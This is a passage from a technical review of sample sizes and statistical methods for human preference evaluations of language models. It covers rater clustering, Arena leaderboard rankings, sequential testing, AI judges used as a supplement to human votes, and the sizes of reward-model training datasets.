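| 20 raters with 50 prompts each, none shared | 1,000 | 2.9 points | 290 |
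| 100 raters with 10 prompts each, none shared | 1,000 | 1.9 points | 690 |
| 20 raters with 500 prompts each, none shared | 10,000 | 2.5 points | 385 |

Hiring 100 raters instead of 20 improves precision far more than paying the same 20 for ten times as many comparisons.

New raters cost money to recruit and train, so the cheapest design usually has each of them make more than one comparison. For a given budget, the variance is lowest when

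comparisons per rater = √[(cost of a new rater / cost of a comparison) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a new rater costs as much as 20 comparisons, the best workload is about 20 comparisons per rater when ρ is 0.05 and about 45 when ρ is 0.01. The same reasoning applies to prompts. In the example, if paying an expert to write each prompt costs as much as ten labels, it is best to collect about ten labels per prompt, but only one if prompts are free.

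The pilot is the weak point of this plan because it estimates the rater component from only ten people. A 95% interval for that component runs from roughly 0.003 to 0.054, so ρ could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.2. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which uses D-studies for evaluations with automated judges, recommends a small pilot to find the sources of variance. It also warns against applying the results mechanically, because they depend on which prompts and judges the pilot included. A developer who has old comparisons with rater identifiers can probably estimate ρ better from those than from a new pilot.

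Language model researchers have only recently begun to use generalizability theory, according to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial for applied linguists. In testing, where the theory is traditionally used, more prompts can sometimes make up for fewer raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that a writing test with a single human rater could reach its target reliability with at least four prompts for each type of task.

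More prompts do not always help. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own benchmark, for which three Bangla speakers had scored how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The usual analysis, which ignores differences between raters, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When they treated the raters as a sample from a larger population, no pair differed significantly. Dropping one rater moved Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first, and dropping another moved it to last.

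Their D-study measures reliability as the share of variation in the models' average scores that reflects real differences between the models. They estimated it at 0.34 and calculated that reaching the conventional 0.8 would take 27 raters. With three raters, no number of sentences would reach 0.8. The figure of 27 is probably optimistic. The standard estimate of the real variation is based on the mean square for models (11.85) minus the mean square for raters' disagreements about the models (20.25). The difference is negative, so these data contain no evidence of real differences for extra raters to detect.

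### Simulations with three raters and 100 items

Card and colleagues asked how well typical rating studies detect a difference between two models. In human evaluations from a 2019 conference, the most common design had three workers rate each of 100 items. To simulate this design realistically, they fitted mixed-effects models to several large rating datasets and estimated how much average ratings, and the difference in ratings between two models, vary across workers and items. They then simulated 200 experiments for each design.

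With the variation typical of most of the datasets, a design with three workers and 100 items reached 80% power only if the difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close to a whole point on a five-point scale. In a second scenario with less variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required at least ten workers.

The variance formula explains both results. In the first scenario, workers' opinions of the gap between the models had a standard deviation of 0.11. The corresponding figure for items was 0.14, and the residual was 0.26. Each worker rates both models, so the residual counts twice, and the variance of the estimated difference is

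0.11²/3 + 0.14²/100 + 2 × 0.26²/300 = 0.0040 + 0.0002 + 0.0005

The standard error is 0.068, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times this, or 0.19. The first term, for raters, accounts for 86% of the variance, so even an unlimited number of items would only lower the minimum detectable effect to 0.18. Ten workers would lower it to 0.11. In the second scenario, the minimum detectable effect with ten workers is about 0.055.

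Three raters are probably even less adequate than the simulations suggest. Card and colleagues counted a result as significant if it was more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, but when nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between three raters, a t-test on their three averages requires 4.3. Card and colleagues recommend more raters per item. In their simulations every rater rates every item, so this also means more raters in total, which reduces the uncertainty from differences between raters. For head-to-head comparisons, they recommend a logistic version of the same mixed-effects model whenever a rater or a pair of responses contributes more than one judgment.

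### How many ratings per item

Researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied this split directly, mainly using ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator fitted to seven datasets of human ratings. The simulator generates ratings from a large pool of people and predictions from two models. Model A's predictions follow the same distribution as the human ratings, while the simulator distorts model B's by a set amount. A test should therefore find A better, and the paper examines how much data that takes.

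In one study, five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common metrics. For mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's prediction and an item's mean human rating, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. When the total number of ratings was fixed, using fewer items with up to 100 ratings each was often better.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) extended the work to categorical ratings, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For every dataset, at least one metric could reliably separate the models with no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten raters per item. In their account of the study, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) argue that the usual one to five raters per item are often not enough.

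Both studies treat the ratings of different items as independent, as if a new group of people rated each item, but raters usually rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by resampling real data in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their datasets, raters judged the toxicity of social media comments in batches of 20. The first resampling method drew raters separately for each comment. The second kept the batches, so a harsh rater was harsh on every comment in a batch.

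Keeping the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result on all eight metrics. With 30% of model B's responses changed at random, the number rose from 500 to 2,500 for four metrics, including accuracy, which compares each model with the raters' most common answer. It rose from 500 to 1,000 for three others, including mean absolute error. These increases are approximate because the study tried only a few budgets, and none between 1,000 and 2,500. For accuracy, the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. With 20% of responses changed, accuracy required 5,000 ratings instead of 1,000.

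Pandita and colleagues also tested DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Tracking raters across conversations did not raise the budget for accuracy above 5,000, but it raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045. For mean absolute error, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100. These budgets are the smallest that gave a p-value below 0.05, not the smallest that gave 80% power, so they are not directly comparable with the sample sizes for win rates.

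### The best split depends on the metric

The finding that ten or more raters per item are best does not apply to an ordinary win rate. The Google and Rochester studies score models' predictions against human ratings, so extra ratings help by making that standard more accurate for each item. A win rate has no such standard, because each comparison directly records which model a person prefers. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, using more than ten raters per item also leaves fewer than 100 prompts, which is very few for a general-purpose chatbot.

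Homan and colleagues explain why the best split between items and raters depends on the metric. Mean absolute error uses the exact size of each gap between prediction and rating, so noise in an item's average rating directly affects the result, and extra ratings reduce that noise. Another metric, which they call Wins, counts the items on which model A comes closer to the human average than model B. A small change in that average usually doesn't change which model is closer, so extra items help more. Korn and Welty report that accuracy against the majority vote also benefits more from extra items, while metrics that capture the full range of opinion benefit more from extra raters.

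The best split varies with the data, even for a single metric. For the Wins metric, Pandita and colleagues found that the smallest sufficient budget used four raters per item for the toxicity comments but 100 for DICES.

Preference comparisons also come with a choice of metric. Suppose that 60% of people prefer model B on three quarters of prompts, and only 40% prefer it on the rest. B's overall win rate is 55%, but most people prefer it on 75% of prompts. An evaluator might count every vote equally, or collect several votes per prompt and count the prompts on which B wins the majority. With 1,000 votes from 1,000 different raters, the results would be:

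| Votes per prompt | Prompts | Expected share of prompts B wins | Distance from 50%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 55% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 200 | 59% | 2.6 |
| 11 | 91 | 63% | 2.4 |

Taking the majority vote on each prompt makes B's lead look larger but makes it harder to detect, because the number of prompts falls faster than the lead grows. The result also depends on the number of votes per prompt, so 59% in one study and 63% in another could describe the same preferences.

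Using many raters per prompt is worthwhile when the evaluator wants to know about individual prompts, such as when testing whether a reward model predicts how divided people are. If opinion on a pair of responses is evenly split, the standard error of the measured split is 16 percentage points with ten raters and 5 with 100. Adding new prompts does not improve that estimate. Repeated labels in training data involve a different trade-off, because the goal there is to predict preferences on new prompts.

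The effect of tracking raters carries over to comparisons, though its size may differ. Part of the variation in ratings comes from leniency. For example, the three Bangla speakers gave average scores of 2.9, 4.4 and 3.3. A comparison removes this variation because a generous rater still has to pick one response. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, found that raters agreed more closely in comparisons than in scores, but the share of comparisons in which they chose option A still ranged from 52.8% to 70% across raters.

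Disagreement among raters about which model is better does not cancel out. In a rating study, it appears as an interaction between raters and models, the component that dominated the emoji benchmark and the first simulation by Card and colleagues. In a comparison study, it is the rater component of the win rate. Estimating that component requires rater identifiers, which Pandita and colleagues note are often missing from public datasets.

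All of this assumes that the raters are a sample from a larger group. If the evaluator only wants to know what these 20 people prefer, the rater term disappears from the formula. Most evaluators want to generalise, which raises the separate question of whom their raters represent.

### Is clustering negligible in Arena votes?

Lee concluded that clustering by prompt hardly affects standard errors for Chatbot Arena votes. Lee compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow votes on the same prompt to be correlated. The median ratio of the two variances was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001. Lee infers that studies miss differences because the margins are small, not because the votes are dependent.

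The check was almost certain to produce this result because Arena visitors write their own prompts, so two votes on the same pair of models almost never share one. In the data Lee analysed, more than 99.9% of the prompt clusters contained a single vote, and only one contained two. With one vote per cluster, m is 1 and the design effect is 1 for any value of ρ. The result confirms that Arena prompts rarely repeat, but it doesn't show how strongly votes on the same prompt would correlate.

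The lack of repeated prompts also undermines Lee's explanation of why curated prompts make models easier to tell apart. Lee bases it on the finding that win rates vary about 1.5 times as much between prompts in the Arena as in MT-Bench. With one vote per prompt, a prompt's win rate is always 0% or 100%, so the Arena figure includes all the disagreement between raters and all the chance in each vote. MT-Bench averages several votes per question, which removes some of that noise. The Arena figure would therefore be higher even if true win rates varied equally between prompts in both.

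Clustering by visitor is a more plausible problem, because one person can vote many times. Its effect on the win rate of a single pair of models is probably small. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if a site drew pairs evenly, a visitor who voted 40 times would have only about a one in five chance of judging any given pair. The same visitor would judge each model about four times, so clustering matters more for a ranking that pools all the votes.

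A few heavy voters can also greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose 900 visitors vote once on a pair and one visitor votes 100 times. The average is 1.1 votes per visitor, but with unequal clusters the design effect formula uses an average weighted by votes, which is 10.9. At a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is about 1.5, so the 1,000 votes carry about as much information as 670 independent votes.

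Lee also calculates how correlation would raise the required sample size, but the result is too pessimistic for most studies because it treats all the judgments as one cluster, as if a single person had made them. On that assumption, a correlation of 0.001 makes it impossible to detect a 55% win rate with 90% power, however many judgments the evaluator collects. If raters make 50 comparisons each, the same correlation raises the requirement only from 1,051 comparisons to about 1,100. To find out where the Arena lies between these cases, an analyst would need anonymous visitor identifiers to recalculate the standard errors by resampling visitors instead of votes.

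## Ranking many models with fewer comparisons

A leaderboard of 20 models covers 190 pairs. Studying each pair separately, with 80% power to detect a 55% win rate, would take about 149,000 comparisons. Evaluators need far fewer because a vote on one pair also gives some information about the others, and because most pairs are easy to tell apart.

### How votes become scores and ranks

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) fits Bradley–Terry scores to all its votes at once, choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. To handle ties, it counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). It then scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a 10-point lead to 51.4%.

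Pooling the votes saves a lot of data. If A beats C more often than B does, that is evidence that A is better than B, even if A and B never meet. For 20 models of similar strength that meet equally often, 19 votes spread over the leaderboard measure the gap between any two scores as precisely as one direct vote on that pair. Measuring all 190 gaps therefore takes 19 times as many votes as measuring one. In the example above, that is about 15,000 votes, compared with 149,000 if each pair is measured separately. This saving depends on the Bradley–Terry model being roughly right.

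Close neighbours need most of the data. It takes about 100 direct comparisons to detect a 100-point gap with 80% power, and about 9,500 to detect a 10-point gap. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the code behind the leaderboard, has an example based on 140,000 votes released in July 2025. These are the top five models:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Possible rank among the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
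| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 2–8 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 2–9 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1078 | 1071–1085 | 2–9 |

The last column applies a rule Arena introduced in November 2025. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. o3 and ChatGPT-4o are about one point apart, so separating them would take around 600,000 direct comparisons, more than four times the number in the whole dataset.

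For a single pair of models, requiring that their confidence intervals not overlap is stricter than testing the difference between them. With intervals of equal width, the gap has to be 41% larger to pass, so detecting a given gap takes twice as many votes. Some strictness is reasonable when a leaderboard has hundreds of pairs, since a few would otherwise look different by chance.

The uncertainty is larger on specialised leaderboards. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked at Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026. The model in first place could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th, and the top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

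### How Arena chooses pairs

The site's 2024 rule favoured the pairs where one more vote would shrink the standard error most. A pair with 10 votes got about 30 times the weight of an equally well-matched pair with 100, so the rule evened out the vote counts. In Sargent and colleagues' model of the 2025 rule, each language model in the top 30% has three times the weight of each model below it, so two models in the top group meet nine times as often as two models outside it.

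Arena's current policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), is typically to sample public models with equal probability, but to sample new and leading models more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. With 1,000 votes, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about ±20 points, which is enough to place a model roughly but not to separate it from its neighbours.

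Sampling leading models more often collects more data where scores are close. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena sampled proprietary models more often than open ones, and criticized this for giving proprietary developers more data. Arena replied that it samples the best models more, regardless of who makes them, to improve the experience for users. Uneven sampling also makes some scores less precise than others. In the table above, the variance of the March preview's score is six times that of the final Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

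Uneven sampling can also bias the scores. If preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs are compared most often. Weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair corrects for this, and Arena also reweights its votes. Sargent and colleagues tested this with simulated votes on ten models, checking how often 90% confidence intervals for the gaps between scores contained the true gap. Under the 2025 rule, the worst of the 45 intervals contained the true gap 72% of the time without reweighting and 88% with it. Under a rule that mostly drew pairs from the current top five, the worst interval contained it 40% of the time without reweighting.

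With the right correction, adaptive sampling is useful. Another of their simulations tested how often an evaluator could identify the best of the ten models from 10,000 votes. Drawing pairs evenly succeeded in 38% of trials, and concentrating votes on models that might still be the best succeeded in 52%.

Arena also collects more votes by turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models. It began doing this in March 2026 and has counted the votes since May. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this narrows the intervals, but the prompts are longer and harder. The new votes also favoured the response on the left and models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat. To remove these two biases, Arena now estimates them along with the scores.

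### When two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove from a leaderboard to change its top model. Their method estimates each vote's influence on the gap between two scores, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to confirm the result. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes moved a different version of GPT-4 into first place. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because the Bradley–Terry model gives them a very low probability.

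This mostly means that the two versions were tied. Huang and colleagues also tried removing a random 1% of votes, and the leader changed in 23 of 100 runs. Removing 1% at random typically moves the gap between two scores by a tenth of its standard error. For the leader to change that often, the gap must have been only about 0.07 standard errors, so an ordinary confidence interval would already have shown that first place was undecided.

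Their result for ranks based on confidence intervals is more informative. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, changed the group of models tied for first place. But the percentage is hard to interpret, because it shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose one model beats another by 5,098 votes to 4,902, which is barely significant. Removing 197 of the winner's votes, or 2% of the total, reverses the result. With a million votes, removing 0.2% is enough to erase a barely significant lead.

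On MT-Bench, changing the top-ranked model required removing 2.7% of the human votes. Huang and colleagues think this share is probably high because of expert raters and carefully written questions, but the dataset's small size of 3,355 votes may also contribute. The figure was 2.2% in a dataset of 278 tennis matches, which had no written questions.

### How many comparisons per essay

Schools and examiners have used a similar method, comparative judgement, to grade essays. Assessors see two essays at a time and choose the better one, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into marks. They set the number of comparisons per essay by a target reliability, the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences in quality. The usual estimate, scale separation reliability, is

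reliability = (variance of scores − average squared standard error) / variance of scores

Verhavert and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 assessments in *A meta analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*. A reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per essay or other performance, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. A score based on m fairly even comparisons has a squared standard error of about 4/m. If the essays' true scores have a standard deviation of 1, so that an essay one standard deviation better wins 73% of the time, the expected reliability is 0.71 with 10 comparisons and 0.90 with 36, close to what they found.

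Language models need more comparisons because they are closer together. In the more recent Arena votes, the preferred model's average win rate of 63.7% corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. A reliability of 0.90 would then take about 144 comparisons per model, and each score would still have a 95% interval of plus or minus 57 Arena points. High reliability means that the scores separate strong from weak, which may be enough for a teacher assigning grades, but determining which of two leading models is better takes much more data.

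The reliability coefficient can also be too high. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* notes that this can happen when certain adaptive algorithms choose the pairs, or when raters have different ideas of what is better. As an example of the first problem, if all the essays are equally good, every choice is a coin flip. An adaptive algorithm that pairs essays with similar current scores will then match the lucky early winners with each other, and the early losers with each other. Few later comparisons test the gap between the two groups, so it persists, and the formula counts it as a real difference in quality.

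Some researchers instead split the assessors into two groups, calculate scores from each and correlate them. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, examined both estimates in 101 datasets from a range of disciplines. For language models, this split usefully exposes disagreement between people, as long as each group's pairs are chosen independently of the other group's votes.

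### A test that can stop at any time

To collect votes only where they are needed, an evaluator has to check the results as they arrive. With an ordinary significance test, each check adds another chance of finding a difference between two equal models. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level after every 100 comparisons, up to 1,000, will find a false difference about 19% of the time.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this with a sequential test based on betting. The test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on model B before every comparison, at even odds. If the gambler stakes 20% of the money each time, a win for B multiplies it by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. When the models are equally good, the two multipliers are equally likely and average to 1, so the gambler's expected total stays at $1, whatever the stakes.

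A gambler who has $1 on average can end up with $20 or more at most one time in twenty, because otherwise the average would be above $1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that the same limit applies to the chance of ever reaching $20. The evaluator can therefore check after every comparison and declare B better once the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive. For a significance level α, the threshold is 1/α.

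Now suppose that B's true win rate is 60%. In a typical run of 100 comparisons, B wins 60 and loses 40, and the gambler has 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about $7.50. The average growth in the logarithm of the money per comparison is

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.020

Reaching $20 therefore takes about ln 20 / 0.020, or 149 comparisons. The 20% stake gives the fastest growth for this win rate, since the best stake for a win rate p is 2p − 1.

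Since nobody knows beforehand which model is better, the full test adds a second gambler who bets on A, and it picks the model whose backer reaches the threshold first. If one model is better, the chance of picking the wrong one is at most 5%. If the two are equal, either gambler might reach the threshold by luck, so keeping false positives at 5% requires a threshold of $40. With that threshold, the test takes an average of 183 comparisons at a 60% win rate.

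| True win rate | Sequential test, ideal stakes | Fixed study, 80% power, margin known |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,610 | 4,906 |
| 55% | 737 | 785 |
| 60% | 183 | 197 |
| 65% | 81 | 88 |
| 82% | 17 | 19 |

The figures in both columns hold only if the win rate is known in advance. In practice, the gambler has to learn the best stake from earlier comparisons and can get it wrong. At a true win rate of 60%, a gambler who stakes 40% of their wealth each time slowly loses money. Even a good learning rule leaves log wealth lower than the best stake would, by about half the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons, which raises the 183 comparisons to somewhat over 300. A fixed study with 90% power needs only 263, if the planner guesses the margin correctly.

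The sequential test does not require this guess. A fixed study planned for a 55% win rate uses 1,051 comparisons on every pair, including the many pairs where a few dozen would be enough.

### Sorting models with the test

To rank many models, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use the test inside a sorting algorithm, which selects the next pair to compare. Merge sort, for example, can order 46 models by comparing at most 213 of the 1,035 possible pairs. They also allow a higher error rate for pairs that take many comparisons to separate, especially close ones, where a mistake does less harm to the ranking.

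In tests that replayed existing labels from three datasets, the method used 7% of the labels in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the judgments instead of people. It used 9.7% of the 140,000 Arena votes and about 22% of the labels in a smaller Arena dataset.

They scored each ranking by its average agreement with the votes on each pair. A random order scores 50%. On the larger Arena dataset, Bradley–Terry scores based on all the votes reached 62.6%, while the method reached 61.0% with quicksort and 60.1% with merge sort. The method therefore kept 80–87% of the improvement over a random order while using a tenth of the votes.

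It is less clear how much of the saving comes from adaptive testing. The main comparison omits an obvious alternative, fitting Bradley–Terry scores to a random tenth of the votes. Each model would still have around 600 votes and a standard error of about 14 points. The models' scores have a standard deviation of nearly 90, so the ranking would probably be almost as good.

The replay also could not properly test the method on close pairs, because the larger Arena dataset has only about 135 votes per pair and detecting a 55% win rate requires several hundred. In the smaller dataset, where every pair has fewer than 100 votes, the method identified the correct winner only 86% of the time.

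### Whether choosing prompts helps

The method also tries to choose informative prompts. Suppose B's 60% win rate is the average of 80% on coding prompts and 40% on essay prompts, which users send in equal numbers. The gambler who bets on B will make money faster on coding prompts. Drawing more of them without a correction would overstate B's win rate, so after each comparison the test multiplies the gambler's money by the prompt's normal probability divided by the probability used to draw it.

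With ideal stakes and a $20 threshold, the best choice is to draw coding prompts 54% of the time, which reduces the expected number of comparisons from 149 to 128. Even if the evaluator could predict every vote perfectly from the prompt, the number would only fall to about 76.

Real predictions are much worse. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash predict preferences from the prompt text and earlier votes. Using these predictions to choose prompts required fewer comparisons than random selection in 57–59% of trials, where 50% would mean no benefit. On the larger Arena dataset, it was 57% with a standard error of 7 points. Choosing the prompts with the most uncertain outcomes, a common strategy in machine learning, did worse than random selection on all three datasets.

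Lee reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from a theorem about dividing comparisons among types of prompt. In the worst case, no division does substantially better than a proportional one, in which each type's share of comparisons matches its share of users' prompts. Suppose code and essay prompts are equally common, and an evaluator uses 800 of 1,000 comparisons on code and 200 on essays. If the models differ only on essays, the study has as much information about that difference as a proportional study with 400 comparisons.

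The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Lee's theorem applies to the worst possible pattern of differences, while Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the pattern is partly predictable. If all prompts are equally informative, which Lee calls diffuse signal, their formula also gives no saving.

Lee's theorem covers any difference between models on any type of prompt, while the betting test detects only a difference in overall win rate, so it misses differences that cancel out across prompt types. The betting test is enough for a developer choosing one model for all users, but not for one who can send code and essays to different models.

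Lee's theorem also holds only up to unspecified constants, so it rules out large improvements from clever allocation but not a saving of 15%, or even half. Lee shows that allocation can help when the difference is concentrated in a few types of prompt. The evaluator first screens every type with a small sample, then uses the remaining comparisons on the types with the largest differences. With 20 types, Lee's recommended minimum for screening is about 30 comparisons per type, or 600 in total, more than twice what a fixed study needs to detect an overall win rate of 60%.

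### AI judges as a supplement to human votes

An AI judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses, can make thousands of comparisons cheaply, but its preferences may differ systematically from people's. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human comparisons to correct for this difference. Suppose an AI judge prefers model B on 60% of 100,000 prompts. On a random 1,000 of these, people prefer B on 54% and the AI judge prefers B on 59%. The AI judge is 5 points too favourable to B on this sample, so subtracting 5 points from the original 60% gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

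How much this improves precision depends on how often the AI judge agrees with individual human votes. If it disagrees with 35% of them, the correction has a variance of about 0.35 per human comparison, while the human votes alone have a variance of 0.25. Using the AI judge at full strength would then make the estimate worse. The solution is to give its votes less weight. When both sets of votes are evenly split, the best weight is the correlation between them, which is twice the agreement rate minus one. The required number of human comparisons falls by the square of that correlation, assuming unlimited AI comparisons:

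| Agreement with human votes | Correlation | Human comparisons saved |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 4% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 16% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 36% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 64% |

People often disagree, which limits how well any AI judge can predict a single vote. Sargent and colleagues prove that when human preferences are noisy, an evaluator has to keep collecting human votes on every pair to measure that pair's win rate at the usual rate of precision.

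The correction also extends to leaderboards that choose pairs adaptively. In a simulation with ten models, 10,000 human votes and 30,000 prompts with only AI judgments, it reduced the squared error of the scores by 30–36%, depending on how the leaderboard chose pairs. Reaching the same accuracy would therefore take about a third fewer human votes. The ranking improved less, with the average number of possible ranks per model falling only from 2.07 to 1.87.

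These savings would probably be smaller with real raters. The simulated human votes came from a reward model that always gives the same answer for the same two responses, whereas real raters are less consistent and therefore harder to predict.

A second simulation varied the quality of the AI judge and measured how much an evaluator could save by running expensive models less often without losing precision. The saving was 53% when the judge's predictions matched the true preference probabilities, 14% when their correlation with those probabilities was 0.71, and 0.2% when the predictions were uninformative.

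Choosing a good AI judge also takes human data. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied 11 rating tasks where more than one answer may be reasonable. Judges chosen for their agreement with people who could give only one answer performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using all the answers people found reasonable. This matters most when an AI judge replaces human raters. In prediction-powered inference on forced choices, the judge's agreement with those choices determines how many human labels are saved.

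Adding more AI judges helps less than it would if they were independent, because they tend to share preferences, such as favoring longer answers. By the design effect formula, ten judges whose votes on the same comparison have a correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.4 independent votes. If each has a correlation of 0.5 with human votes, one judge reduces the number of human comparisons needed by 25%, and the average of all ten reduces it by about 34%.

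*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) tries to rank a new model without any human votes on it. It uses past human and AI comparisons of older models to estimate each AI judge's biases, such as a preference for certain lengths or formats, and corrects the judges' votes on the new model accordingly. This could save the most human effort, but it depends on the judges' biases carrying over to the new model. If the new model has a style that appeals to AI judges more than to people, and the older models lacked that style, the past comparisons will not reveal the bias.

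## How developers have set the size of training datasets

Developers who train reward models have mostly decided how many comparisons to collect as they go, rather than calculating the number from a margin in advance, as an evaluator can. They collect comparisons, check how well the reward model predicts new ones, and continue while accuracy rises and money lasts. With this approach, published datasets grew from tens of thousands of human comparisons to more than a million between 2020 and 2023.

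### Five datasets, 2020–2023

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had raters compare summaries of Reddit posts, and trained reward models on about 65,000 of these comparisons. They did not justify the total, but mentioned that the training set took raters thousands of hours. They also trained reward models on smaller portions of the data, starting at 8,000 comparisons, to see how accuracy grew with more data.

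OpenAI's next dataset was smaller, and evaluation partly determined its size. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers from a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering. They needed many of these comparisons to choose between training settings and did not want to waste them, so they combined comparisons of answers from many versions of the model into one dataset. They trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

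To collect comparisons for InstructGPT faster, OpenAI asked raters to rank several responses at once instead of showing them one pair at a time. It collected only one rater's judgment for most comparisons "for cost reasons". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* does not explain why OpenAI stopped at 33,000 prompts, and it has no learning curve for the amount of data. It reports that data collection and training together cost a small fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, so OpenAI could probably have afforded more data.

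*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons in three rounds. Raters talked to a model and chose between two responses at each turn. The first round produced 86,000 comparisons. The second produced 54,000, with a reward model choosing which responses to show from several candidates, usually 16. The third produced 22,000, using chatbots that Anthropic had trained against its reward models and replaced about once a week for five weeks. The total is about 162,000 comparisons from only about 40,000 conversations, since a typical conversation supplied four.

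Bai and colleagues preferred quantity because they hoped that a large, varied and lightly checked dataset would be about as cost-effective as a smaller, intensively validated one. They continued collecting data after the first round because a reward model trained on mostly mediocre responses struggles to tell excellent ones apart once the chatbot improves. To separate the benefit of newer data from the benefit of more data, they compared chatbots whose reward models had trained on datasets of the same size. Raters preferred the chatbot whose reward model had trained partly on newer comparisons.

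Meta collected a much larger dataset of 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, because Meta kept adding raters and the raters became faster. Like Anthropic, Meta collected comparisons weekly because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the chatbot starts to write responses unlike those it was trained on. Before each new round of training, Meta therefore gathered comparisons of the latest version's responses.

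Touvron and colleagues at Meta did decide when to stop collecting another kind of data, the example answers that people write for a model to imitate. They found that tens of thousands were enough for good results and stopped at 27,540. When they examined 180 examples closely, the model's own answers were often as good as the human ones, which suggested moving effort to comparisons. They describe no decision about when to stop collecting comparisons. They plotted the reward model's accuracy after each batch, judged that it had "not yet plateaued", and took this as a sign that more data would help. They do not explain why they stopped after the fourteenth batch.

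### What another doubling buys

Three of the five projects published a figure for how much accuracy rises when the amount of data doubles, or a formula that gives one:

| Project | Comparisons in training | Gain from doubling the data | Gain from doubling the reward model's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 65,000 | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Nakano and colleagues | 16,000 | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
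| Bai and colleagues | 96,000 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |

The Anthropic figures follow from a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. The paper does not state the base of the logarithm next to the formula, but elsewhere it gives log(64) as about 4.2, so the logarithm is natural. Doubling D therefore adds 0.015 × 0.693, or 1.0 percentage points. With base 10, the increase would be less than half a point.

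For Anthropic's largest reward model, with 52 billion parameters, the formula gives an accuracy of 71.5% with 80,000 comparisons and 72.6% with 160,000. To reach 75%, Anthropic would need about 800,000 comparisons. That figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data, and accuracy must level off eventually, if only because raters' choices are partly random.

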